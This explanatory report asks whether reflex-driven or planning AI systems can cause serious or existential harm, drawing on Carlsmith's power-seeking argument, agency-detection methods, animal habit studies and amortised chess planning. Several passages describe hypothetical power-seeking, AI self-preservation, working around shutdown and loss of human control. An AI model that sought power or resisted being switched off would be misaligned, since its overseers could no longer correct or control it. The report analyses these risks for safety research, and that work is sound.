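# Reflex-driven and strategic AI systems: which can cause serious harm, and how

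## What the question is: reflexes, plans and degrees of harm

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems respond to each situation by a fixed rule. Others predict the results of their possible actions, sometimes including how people would react, and choose on that basis. Researchers disagree about how much of the danger from AI depends on this difference, and specifically about whether a system could cause a catastrophe without reasoning about consequences.

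*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contrasts pulling your hand away from a hot stove with planning and taking a trip from New York to San Francisco. The hand moves because the nervous system follows a simple if-then rule, without weighing alternatives. The traveller uses some picture of how the world works (flights fill up, airports take time to reach) to predict where different choices lead, and picks the ones that end in San Francisco. If the airline cancels the flight, the traveller can use the same picture to find another route, whereas the stove reflex has no comparable way to adapt.

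### Reflex systems and strategic systems

In this report, a *reflex system* is one whose action follows from its current input and state by a fixed rule, without comparing the consequences of alternatives when it acts. An engineer may have written the rule, or training may have produced it. Researchers call a rule that maps a system's observations to its actions a *policy*, and most of the policies they study are learned. A common way to learn one is *reinforcement learning*, in which developers reward a system for desirable outputs and penalise it for undesirable ones until the rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. The rewards shape the policy during training, but the trained policy may then act without calculating anything about the future, so even a very skilled system can be a reflex system.

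Carlsmith calls the other way of acting *agentic planning*, which means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. The model represents which actions cause which outcomes, and the planner chooses actions whose outcomes rate well by its own criteria. Any internal machinery qualifies if it works closely enough to this description for the description to predict what the system does. A planner in his sense need not have long-term goals, plan all the time, or be easy to recognise as a planner.

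He does exclude text that only looks like a plan. A *language model* learns to predict what comes next from a large amount of text, and developers usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. If it is asked to continue a document that begins by announcing an excellent business plan, it will write a business plan. But it counts as a planner only if it chose those words because of what they would bring about.

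A planner has *strategic awareness* if its model of the world is good enough to represent the effects of gaining or losing power over people and the environment, and it uses that model in planning. Carlsmith's rough test is whether the model could predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if the system had more computing power or tried to stop humans from turning it off. A *strategic system* has both agentic planning and strategic awareness. It can still be clumsy, and a reflex system can be highly skilled. Carlsmith therefore adds a separate condition, advanced capability, before he treats a system as a possible threat to everyone. A system meets this condition if it beats the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science, hacking or persuasion.

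All of this is a matter of degree. Carlsmith grants that complex thought consists of many simple if-thens, and he says that being unclear about these concepts is one of the most likely ways for arguments like his to mislead.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines agency by behaviour alone, as consistently steering outcomes toward a target despite obstacles. By that definition a thermostat is nearly an agent, since it brings the room back to its set temperature after somebody opens a window. Carlsmith stresses planning partly to avoid this result, because people readily say a thermostat is "trying" to hold a temperature but are less tempted to say that it plans to.

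The choice of definition matters because of *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that planners with very different goals tend to seek power, resources and self-preservation because these help with almost any goal. A system for designing drugs and a system for trading shares could both use more computers, and neither can finish its work if somebody switches it off. The thesis applies to systems that compare consequences. A thermostat would hold its temperature more reliably if nobody could unplug it, but it has no representation of that fact. Not every capable planner has to seek power, since that depends on its objective and the constraints around it, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* Carlsmith uses the thesis to argue that power-seeking is the most salient route from unintended AI behaviour to existential catastrophe.

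### Narrow and general are a separate distinction

AI is *narrow* when it is competent in one domain or a few. *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion* (Krakovna, 2015) gives chess and Jeopardy as examples, and contrasts narrow AI with a general AI that could perform most tasks humans can. Whether a system is narrow or general doesn't determine whether it is reflex-driven or strategic, as four examples show.

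| System | Range of tasks | Does it plan? | Strategic awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | One | No | None |
| AlphaGo | One game | Yes, on the board | None |
| Bare text predictor, such as GPT-3 | Very broad | Disputed | Only if it plans, and uses what it has learned about power to do so |
| Language-model agent with tools | Very broad | Yes | A matter of degree |

The thermostat is easy to classify, but AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is harder. Carlsmith counts it as an agentic planner because it looks ahead through possible moves and evaluates the positions they lead to. But its model of the world covers only the board, so it can't represent its operators, the machine it runs on, or an off switch. This report calls such a system a *local planner*.

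Carlsmith puts self-driving cars in roughly the same place, though he notes that he hadn't investigated them closely. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, likewise describe a robotic car as having a main goal, changing subgoals and a model that includes the consequences of its own actions. Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), use autonomous driving as an example of AI that is both narrow and agentic. We can therefore infer almost nothing about whether a system plans from the fact that it is narrow.

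The text predictor is the hard case. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could produce passable text on nearly any subject. It is an open question whether such a model does something like planning while it composes a sentence, and Carlsmith notes that the outputs alone may not settle it.

A language-model agent may contain the same kind of model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers surround a model with "scaffolding", software that gives it memory, a web browser and control of a computer, so that it can work through a task step by step. The user states a goal in ordinary language. Manus, a commercial agent of this kind, searches the web, writes software and makes purchases. Whether something plans can therefore depend on the whole system, and examining the model alone may give the wrong answer.

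It is harder to say how strategically aware such an agent is. Its model was trained on a lot of text about money, authority and computers, and can usually explain how being switched off would affect an unfinished task. Under Carlsmith's definition, this knowledge counts as strategic awareness only when the agent uses it to make plans, which it might do on one task but not the next.

### Three sizes of harm

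The word "catastrophe" causes nearly as much confusion as "agent", because writers apply it to events that differ in size by a factor of many thousands.

*Serious harm* here means many deaths, billions of dollars in losses, or anything worse. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of a state law on large AI developers, sets a threshold near the bottom of this range. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person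 did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. A model could help with a weapon without planning anything itself, so the definition includes risks from systems that aren't strategic.

*Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) sets the threshold for a *global catastrophe* at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, according to a review by Baum (2009). That is 200,000 times the Californian threshold in deaths and 10,000 times in money. One of Carlsmith's premises is that some AI systems will seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage, a figure between the two thresholds. He treats the step from there to the disempowerment of humanity as a separate premise, which could be false even if this one is true.

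An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment, and they insist that each needs its own argument. An argument that humanity would go extinct, for example, has to explain why intervention would fail and why nobody would survive or adapt anywhere, even though people live in widely scattered places under very different conditions. Disempowerment could happen without any disaster, as people living in material comfort hand over one decision after another until they have no realistic way of taking them back. Whether a catastrophe is existential therefore depends on more than its death toll. A permanent loss of control would qualify even if it killed nobody, but a war that killed a billion people would not if the survivors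 could rebuild.

There are two questions about reflex systems: whether they can do serious harm, and whether they can do the kind of harm people fear from strategic systems, which is humanity ending or losing control of its future. People often treat evidence about one as evidence about the other. A fatal industrial accident shows that a machine without a strategy can kill, which hardly anyone denies, but it doesn't show whether such a machine could end civilisation. And even if only a strategic system could permanently disempower humanity, a badly automated chemical plant could still seriously harm the people who live near it.

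### How the question arose

The older worry was about machines that surpass people. In 1965 the computer scientist I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion", in which an ultraintelligent machine designs still better machines. Fifty years later, Krakovna argued that general AI would pose an existential risk even if such an explosion were impossible, partly because of instrumental convergence. Her list of dangers also included a surprise that narrow AI had already produced. Researchers had set a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by variation and selection, to produce an oscillator on a configurable circuit board. The algorithm instead produced a makeshift radio that picked up the oscillation from nearby computers. Its search had found an answer the researchers had not thought of, without any strategy. Krakovna expected the surprises from general AI to be far worse.

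The argument has since taken a standard form. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) summarises it as the claim that more capable systems will pursue longer-range goals with less supervision, and that those goals will probably come into tension with human flourishing, for instance because the systems converge on accumulating resources. On this account, capable systems become dangerous as their agency grows.

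Turchin and Denkenberger complained that public debate clustered around two extremes, mild problems such as unemployment and a superintelligence fixated on making paperclips. To cover a wider range, they classified catastrophes by how powerful the AI is and by whose agency causes them. The levels of power run from narrow AI, through "young" AI, which is somewhat above human level and still has to fight for its survival, to "mature" AI, which has taken over the world. The agency may belong to people (through error, terrorism or calculated risk-taking), to the AI, to several parties interacting, or to nobody.

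The catastrophes they list for the narrow AI of their own day include an accident in critical infrastructure, terrorists using AI in biotechnology, a state or company gaining a decisive advantage over its rivals, and AI speeding up work on other weapons of mass destruction. Their table lists no narrow AI catastrophe under the AI's own agency, so people supply the plan in any that involves one.

They think a computer virus with some narrow AI in it would not cause an extinction-level catastrophe if it affected only one domain, such as civilian infrastructure or military robots. In their view, a global catastrophe becomes possible if somebody programs such a virus for maximum damage and either many of them spread at once or one reaches almost every computerised system. They also discuss nuclear command, where an early-warning alert starts a preprogrammed chain of events and leaves people minutes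 to decide. This is close to a pure reflex that can release enormous force, and they credit quick human intervention with preventing war after computer errors.

Turchin and Denkenberger list possibilities in their classification and leave the relative probabilities to future work. Some entries assume technology that did not exist at the time, such as billions of sophisticated robots for a virus to seize. They define "catastrophe" as extinction or the end of civilisation, a stricter definition than Bostrom and Cirkovic's. However, their "narrow" level includes much more than reflex systems, such as viruses that may model the outside world and adapt to it. If such a virus did bring down civilisation, it would show that narrow AI can be catastrophic, but not that a reflex system can.

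By late 2026 developers were selling their strongest models as agents that plan. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the work of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes a sharp rise in the deployment of agents during 2025 that continued into early 2026, with their autonomy rising as well. Agents appeal to customers who would often rather ask for a result, such as a finished research project, than supervise each step toward it. Much deployed automation still doesn't plan. Spam filters, fraud checks and industrial controllers mostly apply a rule to each input. Carlsmith noted in 2021 that tasks such as translating languages or classifying proteins seemed to need neither planning nor strategic awareness. He expected strategic systems, if they came, to arrive among a wide variety of other systems that might also have large effects and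 might help to manage the risk.

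## How to tell a reflex from a plan

Engineers can say that AlphaGo plans and a spam filter doesn't, because they know which program searches through future moves. Nobody knows an animal's workings that well, and people often don't know a large neural network's either. They then have to infer how the system makes choices by watching what it does, or by changing its surroundings and seeing how its behaviour changes. Biologists, psychologists and computer scientists have all found ways to do this, but every method misclassifies something, which matters if we want to use planning as a sign of danger.

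### The wasp that repeats itself

The most famous example of a reflex that looks like a plan is a story about *Sphex*, a digger wasp. She paralyses a cricket to feed her young, drags it to the edge of her burrow, goes inside alone as if to check it, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If somebody moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the edge and goes in to check again. In the usual telling, she repeats this every time the cricket is moved, and one experimenter is said to have made her do it forty times. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter popularised the story, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mechanical behaviour that seems intelligent.

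In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) went back to the original reports and found that the evidence had been mixed from the start. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who published the experiment in 1879, moved one wasp's cricket forty times. But when he tried a second colony of the same species, the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after a few trials. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham later tested another species of *Sphex*, and their wasp broke out of the routine within eight trials on each of the three days they described. A popular biology book of 1931 gave both Fabre's forty repetitions and the Peckhams' result in a single paragraph. Wooldridge, an engineer who seems to have taken the story from that book, left the Peckhams out of his own book in 1963, and cognitive scientists went on quoting him for decades.

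In a later and much larger study, published in 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps to as many as 15 different places each. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all 15 times, ten broke the loop, five gave up searching for the prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons.

This test measures whether behaviour stays the same under repeated interruption. Unchanged behaviour is weak evidence of a reflex, because repetition is sometimes sensible. Some digger wasps use the visit to turn round inside the burrow so they can grab the prey head first. Brockmann thought the repeated visits were almost certainly adaptive, since prey can get stuck if the wasp pulls it in backwards. It is also weak evidence of a plan if the wasp stops repeating the inspection. If her urge to inspect faded a little with each visit, she would eventually skip the inspection without picturing any result.

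A rigid routine is also weak evidence about the rest of an animal's behaviour. Keijzer describes another digger wasp, *Ammophila adriaansei*, that could be made to repeat the routine up to twenty times. But the same species looks after several nests at once. After a single inspection of a nest, the wasp adjusts how many caterpillars she brings to it, and the effect can last into the next day.

### Spoiling the reward

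Psychologists have a better experiment, *outcome devaluation*, which changes how much the animal wants the result without changing the routine. In 1981, Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets (*Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*). They then paired the pellets with injections of lithium chloride, which made the rats ill, until the rats ate fewer pellets. Finally, they gave the rats the lever again.

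During this last stage the lever delivers no pellets, so the rat can't learn from pressing it that the pellets now disgust it. To press less, it has to combine two things it learned separately: pressing produces pellets, and pellets make it ill. Adams and Dickinson's rats did press less, as a rat should if it presses to get pellets. If the lever simply triggered pressing, they should have carried on.

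Other rats keep pressing the lever, depending on how they were trained. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* describes experiments in which the lever slid into the cage at the start of each trial. The researchers devalued the reward by letting the rats eat their fill of it beforehand. Devaluation reduced pressing after one training session, but the rats quickly became insensitive to it with more training.

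In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats learned to press one of two levers depending on a signal. After the lithium treatment they ate far fewer pellets, yet in the test without pellets they pressed the correct lever as often as untreated rats did. Once pressing delivered pellets again, they pressed less than the untreated rats.

The same animal can pass and fail the test in one session. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1*, all the rats received amphetamine, which makes habits form faster, before training. Those with a spoiled reward kept pressing the lever at the usual rate but made fewer visits to the tray where the food arrived. Their pressing no longer depended on the food's value, but their visits to the tray still did. Some of the rats had also received eticlopride, a drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor, and others saline. When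 the nauseating food came back, the saline group pressed less, but the eticlopride group kept pressing about as much as rats whose food was still good. So a reflex can persist even while the animal is experiencing the bad result.

People also mix the two ways of acting. In an experiment from *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, 95 people made a series of two-stage choices for rewards, some of which later lost their value. Their choices showed signs of simple trial and error and also of reasoning about where each first choice led. People who relied more on that reasoning were more sensitive to the rewards' loss of value.

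### Stored values and computed values

Reinforcement learning gives a mathematical account of the difference. A *model-free* learner keeps a number Q for each action, which is its running estimate of what that action pays. When it takes the action and receives a payoff r, it updates the number:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far each new payoff moves the estimate. The learner takes the action with the highest Q. These numbers don't represent what the actions lead to, so a stored value of 10 could stand for food, money or points in a game.

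A *model-based* chooser stores two kinds of information separately: what each action leads to, and how much each outcome is worth. It combines them when it has to choose. If P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in situation s leads to outcome s′, and R(s′) is what that outcome is worth, it picks the action with the largest value of

Σ P(s′ | s, a) × R(s′)

summed over all the possible outcomes. A planner that looks several steps ahead adds the value of later outcomes in the same way.

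Suppose that going left has always paid 10 and going right has always paid 6. Left now starts to pay −5, and somebody announces the change. The planner replaces 10 with −5 in its list of what outcomes are worth, compares −5 with 6, and goes right. The model-free learner has nowhere to put the announcement. With α = 0.1, it behaves like this:

| Trial after the change | Stored value of left | Stored value of right | Choice | Payoff |
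|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | Left | −5 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 6 | Left | −5 |
| 3 | 7.15 | 6 | Left | −5 |
| 4 | 5.935 | 6 | Right | 6 |

It goes left three more times and loses 15, while the planner collects 18 over the same three trials. After n bad payoffs the stored value of left is −5 + 15 × (1 − α)ⁿ, so a learner with a smaller α takes longer to switch. With α = 0.01 it would go left 31 times. A larger loss makes the learner switch sooner, but it has to suffer that loss at least once first. If left paid −1,000, the learner with α = 0.1 would switch after a single trial.

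A model-free learner therefore has to experience a harm before it learns to avoid it. This is tolerable when the harm is small and repeatable, but useless when the first occurrence leaves no chance to try again. Developers can partly get around this by letting the learner make its mistakes in a simulation, though this only helps with harms they thought to simulate. A planner will also go left if its model is wrong or nobody has told it about the change. A planner can avoid harms it has never experienced, but the same ability could let it work around the first attempt to switch it off.

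These formulas also reveal a case that outcome devaluation gets wrong. Between the two kinds of learner is a third, which uses what researchers call the *successor representation*. It stores predictions of which situations will follow from the present one, already added up over future steps. *Reward Bases* derives it as follows. Let r be the list of rewards in each situation, T the table of probabilities of moving from one situation to another under the learner's current behaviour, and γ a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value of each situation is then

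V = r + γTr + γ²T²r + … = (I + γT + γ²T² + …)r = Mr

where I is the identity matrix. The learner can build up M from experience and store it. If the pellets become disgusting, it changes one entry in r, multiplies by M and has the right values at once. It passes the devaluation test without searching through any future steps. But if somebody blocks the corridor, M is out of date, and the learner has to relearn it.

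*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* concludes that much of the behaviour researchers had attributed to planning could come from this shortcut. It also notes some early evidence that animals cope with detours, which a simple version of the shortcut can't explain. Researchers can distinguish the shortcut from planning by changing the route as well as the reward. In the experiment in *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, people first saw two sequences of three images, each ending in a different reward. They then saw only the later parts of the sequences. In one condition the rewards had changed places, and in the other the third images had changed places while each kept its old reward. The researchers then asked which starting image people preferred. A person who stores only the predicted end points can adjust when the rewards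 change places but not when the images do. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* points out that failures on such tasks can show which shortcuts a system uses to avoid planning from scratch.

### Russell and Norvig's ladder

Computer scientists who design a system can classify it by its parts. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* arranges agents in a sequence, which driving can illustrate. A *simple reflex agent* applies a rule to what it perceives now, such as braking when the brake lights ahead come on. A *model-based reflex agent* also keeps track of things it can't currently see, such as a car in its blind spot, but still picks its action by rule. A *goal-based agent* works out which turn will bring it to its destination. A *utility-based agent* can also compare routes, for instance when the quicker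 one is more dangerous.

The term "model-based" can be confusing because it has two meanings. In reinforcement learning, it means that the system uses a model to predict the results of its actions. Russell and Norvig's model-based reflex agent uses its model only to work out the current state of the world, so it counts as a reflex system in this report.

Reflex-driven and goal-based systems respond differently when conditions change. If it starts to rain, a goal-based driver can update its estimate of how well the brakes work, which changes every decision that depends on braking. A reflex driver needs a new rule for each of those decisions, unless someone has already written rules for rain.

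The ladder doesn't measure how well an agent performs. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) quotes the textbook's definition of a *rational agent*, which selects the action it should expect to maximise its performance measure, given what it has perceived and what its designers built in. A simple reflex agent can meet that standard if its rule gives the best action in every situation it faces. The ladder is also little help with trained neural networks, which have no component labelled "goal" or "model". A designer may know that a network maps each input straight to an output and still not know whether some of the calculation in between amounts to looking ahead.

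### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. A company that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent by this definition, because it would set a different price if it knew its customers cared more about price. A rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

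In Kenton and colleagues' smallest worked example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it tries to go left, its chance is 0.30. The experimenter can change either probability. If the cheese is moved mostly to the left, an informed mouse will go left. If the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way three times out of four, an informed mouse should also try to go left, away from where the cheese probably is. If the mouse's decision rule changes in these ways, the experimenter can infer that the mouse is making a decision and that its goal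 is the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn this into an algorithm that finds decisions and goals from a set of such experiments.

Surprisingly, a policy that was trained by reinforcement learning and no longer learns is generally not an agent by this definition, but the training process is. For example, if somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, a thermostat already on the wall won't adapt, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues think this helps explain where simple agents get their goal-directedness.

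The definition also doesn't separate reflexes from plans, because it lets the mouse finish learning about the ice through repeated trials before the experimenter records its choice. The model-free learner in the left–right example would therefore pass if it kept learning, since it eventually switches to the right. The causal test detects whether behaviour depends on its consequences, but a system can acquire that dependence by planning, by trial and error, or through a designer's foresight. The test is also hard to apply to a deployed language model. The model's parameters may be frozen, but telling it in a prompt that an action now has a different effect may change what it does, so an experimenter has to decide whether the prompt counts as part of the system.

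Dependence on consequences can still matter for safety when a system does no planning. Kenton and colleagues discuss a recommender system that uses a model of the user to choose articles that maximise *predicted* clicks. Developers commonly build such a model from records of past clicks. If people's opinions responded to the articles differently, the records would be different, and so would the predictions and the choice of articles. By the causal test, the system may therefore be steering opinions in a goal-directed way, whether or not it reasons about opinions when it picks an article. An earlier analysis had judged the design safe because the system had no incentive to change the user's opinions.

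The test also has technical limits. Its result depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the experimenter leaves out the real goal, the algorithm will label one of the goal's causes as the goal. The algorithm also wrongly attributes all decisions to a single agent when a human and a robot share the same objective.

### Which description predicts better?

Dennett's own approach to agency was to ask how we can best predict a thing. We predict a falling stone from physics, and we predict a chess player by asking what they want and what they believe. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this into a calculation. A *device* description gives the system's output for each input. An *agent* description gives a goal and assumes that the system pursues it fairly well, with some rate of error. If the observer starts out thinking that both are equally likely, then

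P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

where each M is the probability that the whole family of descriptions of that kind gives to the observed actions. An agent description gains when a short statement of a goal predicts many actions that would otherwise need a long list of rules.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, each a possible goal. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device description by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured the agent description by about 940 to one. A clumsy route to the blue balloon, which took 66 steps instead of the minimum of 36, gave even stronger evidence of agency, at roughly 98,000 to one. The blue balloon was hard to reach, so a triangle following only simple rules was unlikely to end up there.

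The answer depends on which explanations the observer considers. In one trial the triangle headed for one balloon, turned round and went to another. An observer who allowed for changes of goal strongly favoured the agent description, while one who did not favoured the device description of the same movement. For a random walk, the device description had a probability of 0.92, although neither description predicted the walk well.

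The most important misclassification for this report is treating a purely reactive system as an agent, a problem Orseau and colleagues mention themselves. AlphaGo's *policy network* proposes moves directly from the position on the board, and it plays Go at a high level even without AlphaGo's search through future moves. A list of its numerical weights would be enormous, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts well, so there is a strong reason to describe the network as an agent even though it only reacts. Predicting that a system will behave as if it had a goal is useful, but it doesn't tell us whether the system compares consequences when it acts.

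Kenton and colleagues raise two further objections. If a system makes only one choice between two options, its behaviour is too simple for any goal to describe more briefly. The method also uses only a system's actual behaviour, so it may count the rock in the pipe as an agent, even though an experimenter who swapped the pipe for a wider one would immediately find that it isn't.

### Agency as a matter of degree

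Some researchers place AI systems on a spectrum instead of drawing a line between reflex and planning. According to *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025), the idea of a spectrum in AI goes back to Wooldridge and Jennings in 1995. Their weak notion of agency requires autonomy, interaction with other agents, timely responses to the environment and some initiative in pursuing goals. Their stronger notion adds human-like properties such as belief, intention and obligation. Even then, they complained that "agent" had no definition everyone accepted.

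Chan and colleagues name four characteristics that make an algorithmic system more agentic, especially in combination:

- *underspecification*, the degree to which it can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so
- *directness of impact*, the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between
- *goal-directedness*, the degree to which it acts as if somebody had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective
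- *long-term planning*, the degree to which its design or training leads it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions over a long period

In a literature review done with a search engine, the user types the queries, chooses the papers, reads them and writes the text. A more agentic system would take the topic and do all of this itself, and the user might not be able to say which papers were relevant.

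The list helps anticipate harm because it covers more than planning. A system that acts directly on the world can do damage before anyone notices, whether or not it plans. That breadth also makes the list a poor test of planning. A fixed rule that moves money between accounts without human approval would score high on directness of impact, and a well-trained reflex would score high on goal-directedness. Even the fourth characteristic concerns what the system was made to do, so a policy trained on long games could satisfy it without looking ahead during play.

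Chan and colleagues say that many factory robots are highly autonomous but have no agency, because they work within the factory and affect only the product. That seems right for a robot that repeats a movement, but the reason is about how far the robot's effects reach, and it would apply equally to a robot in the same factory that planned each movement.

### Hard cases

These approaches differ most on the thermostat. Orseau and colleagues, following Dennett, treat it as a borderline case, because the rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as short as the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting". Under the causal definition, a thermostat is not an agent unless its designers count as part of the system.

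A forest fire also tends towards a particular result and often reaches it despite obstacles. Carlsmith mentions that the researcher Katja Grace often uses fires as an example of a non-agent that satisfies many proposed definitions of agency. He excludes fires, along with bottlecaps and balls rolling downhill, because they do nothing close to planning. The causal definition excludes them too, since a fire wouldn't burn differently if burning had different effects on the forest's future.

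AlphaStar, an AI system that plays the computer game StarCraft, is much harder to classify. It carries out complex and flexible strategies over long periods, but Carlsmith leaves open whether it does anything close enough to representing the long-term consequences of its actions. A devaluation experiment would be difficult to run on it. Adams and Dickinson could teach a rat that the pellets were bad without using the lever, but a game-playing policy that has stopped learning may have no separate way to receive the information that a once-valuable building is now worthless. If it kept constructing that building, we wouldn't know whether it couldn't plan or lacked that information.

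With social insects, the system to classify could be a single insect or the whole colony. When ants have two paths to food, they can settle on the shorter one without any ant comparing the two. Each ant leaves scent as it walks and tends to follow the stronger scent. Ants on the shorter path get back sooner, so scent builds up faster there. The scent works rather like the stored value Q, and some ants have to walk a path before the colony can favour it. In this way the colony resembles a model-free learner. The ants' simplicity doesn't rule out a colony that plans, because Carlsmith allows that a planner can consist of many interacting parts, none of which plans. But the colony seems to lack anything that works like a model of where the untried paths lead.

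If all complex cognition is built from simple if-then steps, as Carlsmith says, then finding such steps inside a brain or neural network doesn't show that it is a reflex system. A complete account of how somebody plans a trip to San Francisco would also describe only neurons responding to other neurons. Carlsmith thinks that people often leave the contrast between "heuristics" and more systematic thinking too vague, and he asks instead how similar a behaviour is to planning a trip. They can be similar in several ways, including how sophisticated the system's model is and how flexibly it can revise its plans, so a system may resemble the traveller in one respect and a hand pulling back from a hot stove in another.

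## Trained reflexes that do the work of planning

A reflex system can make the choices a planner would make without doing any planning when it acts. Engineers can build one deliberately by running a search through possible futures in millions of situations, recording the action each search selects, and training a neural network to choose the same actions in a single pass. Researchers call this *amortised planning* because the compute-heavy search is done once, before the system goes into use, and each later decision takes little compute.

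### Copying a chess engine

A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves. A program that considers every move and every reply therefore has about 900 positions to look at, and one that goes a further move and reply ahead has about 810,000. Good programs skip most of these, but they still spend their thinking time searching. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to find out how well a network could play without any of this. The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, worked in four steps:

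1. They collected about 530 million positions from 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess.
2. For every legal move in each position, they gave Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine of the time, 50 milliseconds to search ahead and estimate the chance of winning. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken about 24 years without running searches in parallel.
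3. They trained a *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models, to predict Stockfish's estimate from the position and the move alone. The largest version had 270 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
4. To play, the program asks the network to score each legal move and picks the move with the highest score.

The network divides the range from 0% to 100% into 128 intervals and gives each interval z a probability. The score of move a in position s is the average

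Q(s, a) = Σ z × P(z | s, a)

so if the network gives a probability of 0.7 to a 60% chance of winning and 0.3 to a 50% chance, the move scores 57%. This Q works like the stored value of a model-free learner, except that it comes from another program's search instead of the learner's own wins and losses. Nothing in the procedure requires the network to represent what the opponent will do next.

The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, each requiring a sequence of correct moves. It can't have memorised most of them, because only 1.33% of the starting positions were in its training data.

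| Player | Searches during play? | Puzzles solved | Tournament rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per move | Yes | 99.8% | 2711 |
| Leela Chess Zero with search | Yes | 99.6% | 2858 |
| AlphaZero with search | Yes | 95.6% | 2470 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | No | 95.4% | 2299 |
| Leela's policy network alone | No | 88.6% | 2292 |
| AlphaZero's policy network alone | No | 56.1% | 1777 |

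The comparison is rough because the programs learned in different ways and receive different amounts of the game's history. Still, the network finished 171 points behind AlphaZero with search in the tournament, despite matching it on puzzles, and Stockfish was well ahead of the network on both measures.

The network sometimes drew or even lost games it was winning. Ruoss and colleagues had recorded every move that leads to a forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, so a mate in three moves and a mate in five got the same score. The network also had no memory of its last move, so it could keep switching between winning plans without completing one. To fix this, the team handed over to Stockfish whenever the network's five best moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish also rated them as winning. The network's rating against people therefore includes a little help from search in games it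 had nearly won.

As Ruoss and colleagues point out, a network trained this way is unlikely to play much better than the engine it copies. Developers can raise that limit by repeating the process. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program, plays against itself, using its current network to suggest which moves to search. The search usually finds better moves than the network would alone, and developers then train the network on those moves. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) see a parallel in reasoning models, which are language models that write out chains of reasoning before they answer. Reinforcement learning trains the model on the chains that succeeded. If the parallel holds, a language model may come to do immediately some of what it once had to work out step by step.

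### The cat and the mouse

Evolution and experience can produce reflexes like these without anyone recording a planner's answers. In a 2021 conversation, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, and Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, discussed how a cat catches a mouse. Yudkowsky doubted that the cat imagines several futures and picks one. He suggested that when it misses a mouse, many small parts of its brain change a little and respond differently to the next mouse. Each response is a pattern look-up, in which a certain sight triggers a certain movement. Someone who examined the look-ups one at a time might find no search. But they all still help the cat catch the mouse, because past misses adjusted them and evolution had already shaped the brain that makes the adjustments.

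Ngo had cited the visual cortex as an example of impressive cognition that only recognises patterns. Yudkowsky replied that no animal consists of only a visual cortex. He also suggested testing whether a part of the brain belongs to the goal-directed process by asking whether it changes when the animal fails to catch a mouse. This is close to the view of Kenton and colleagues, who trace a simple agent's goal-directedness to the process that trained it.

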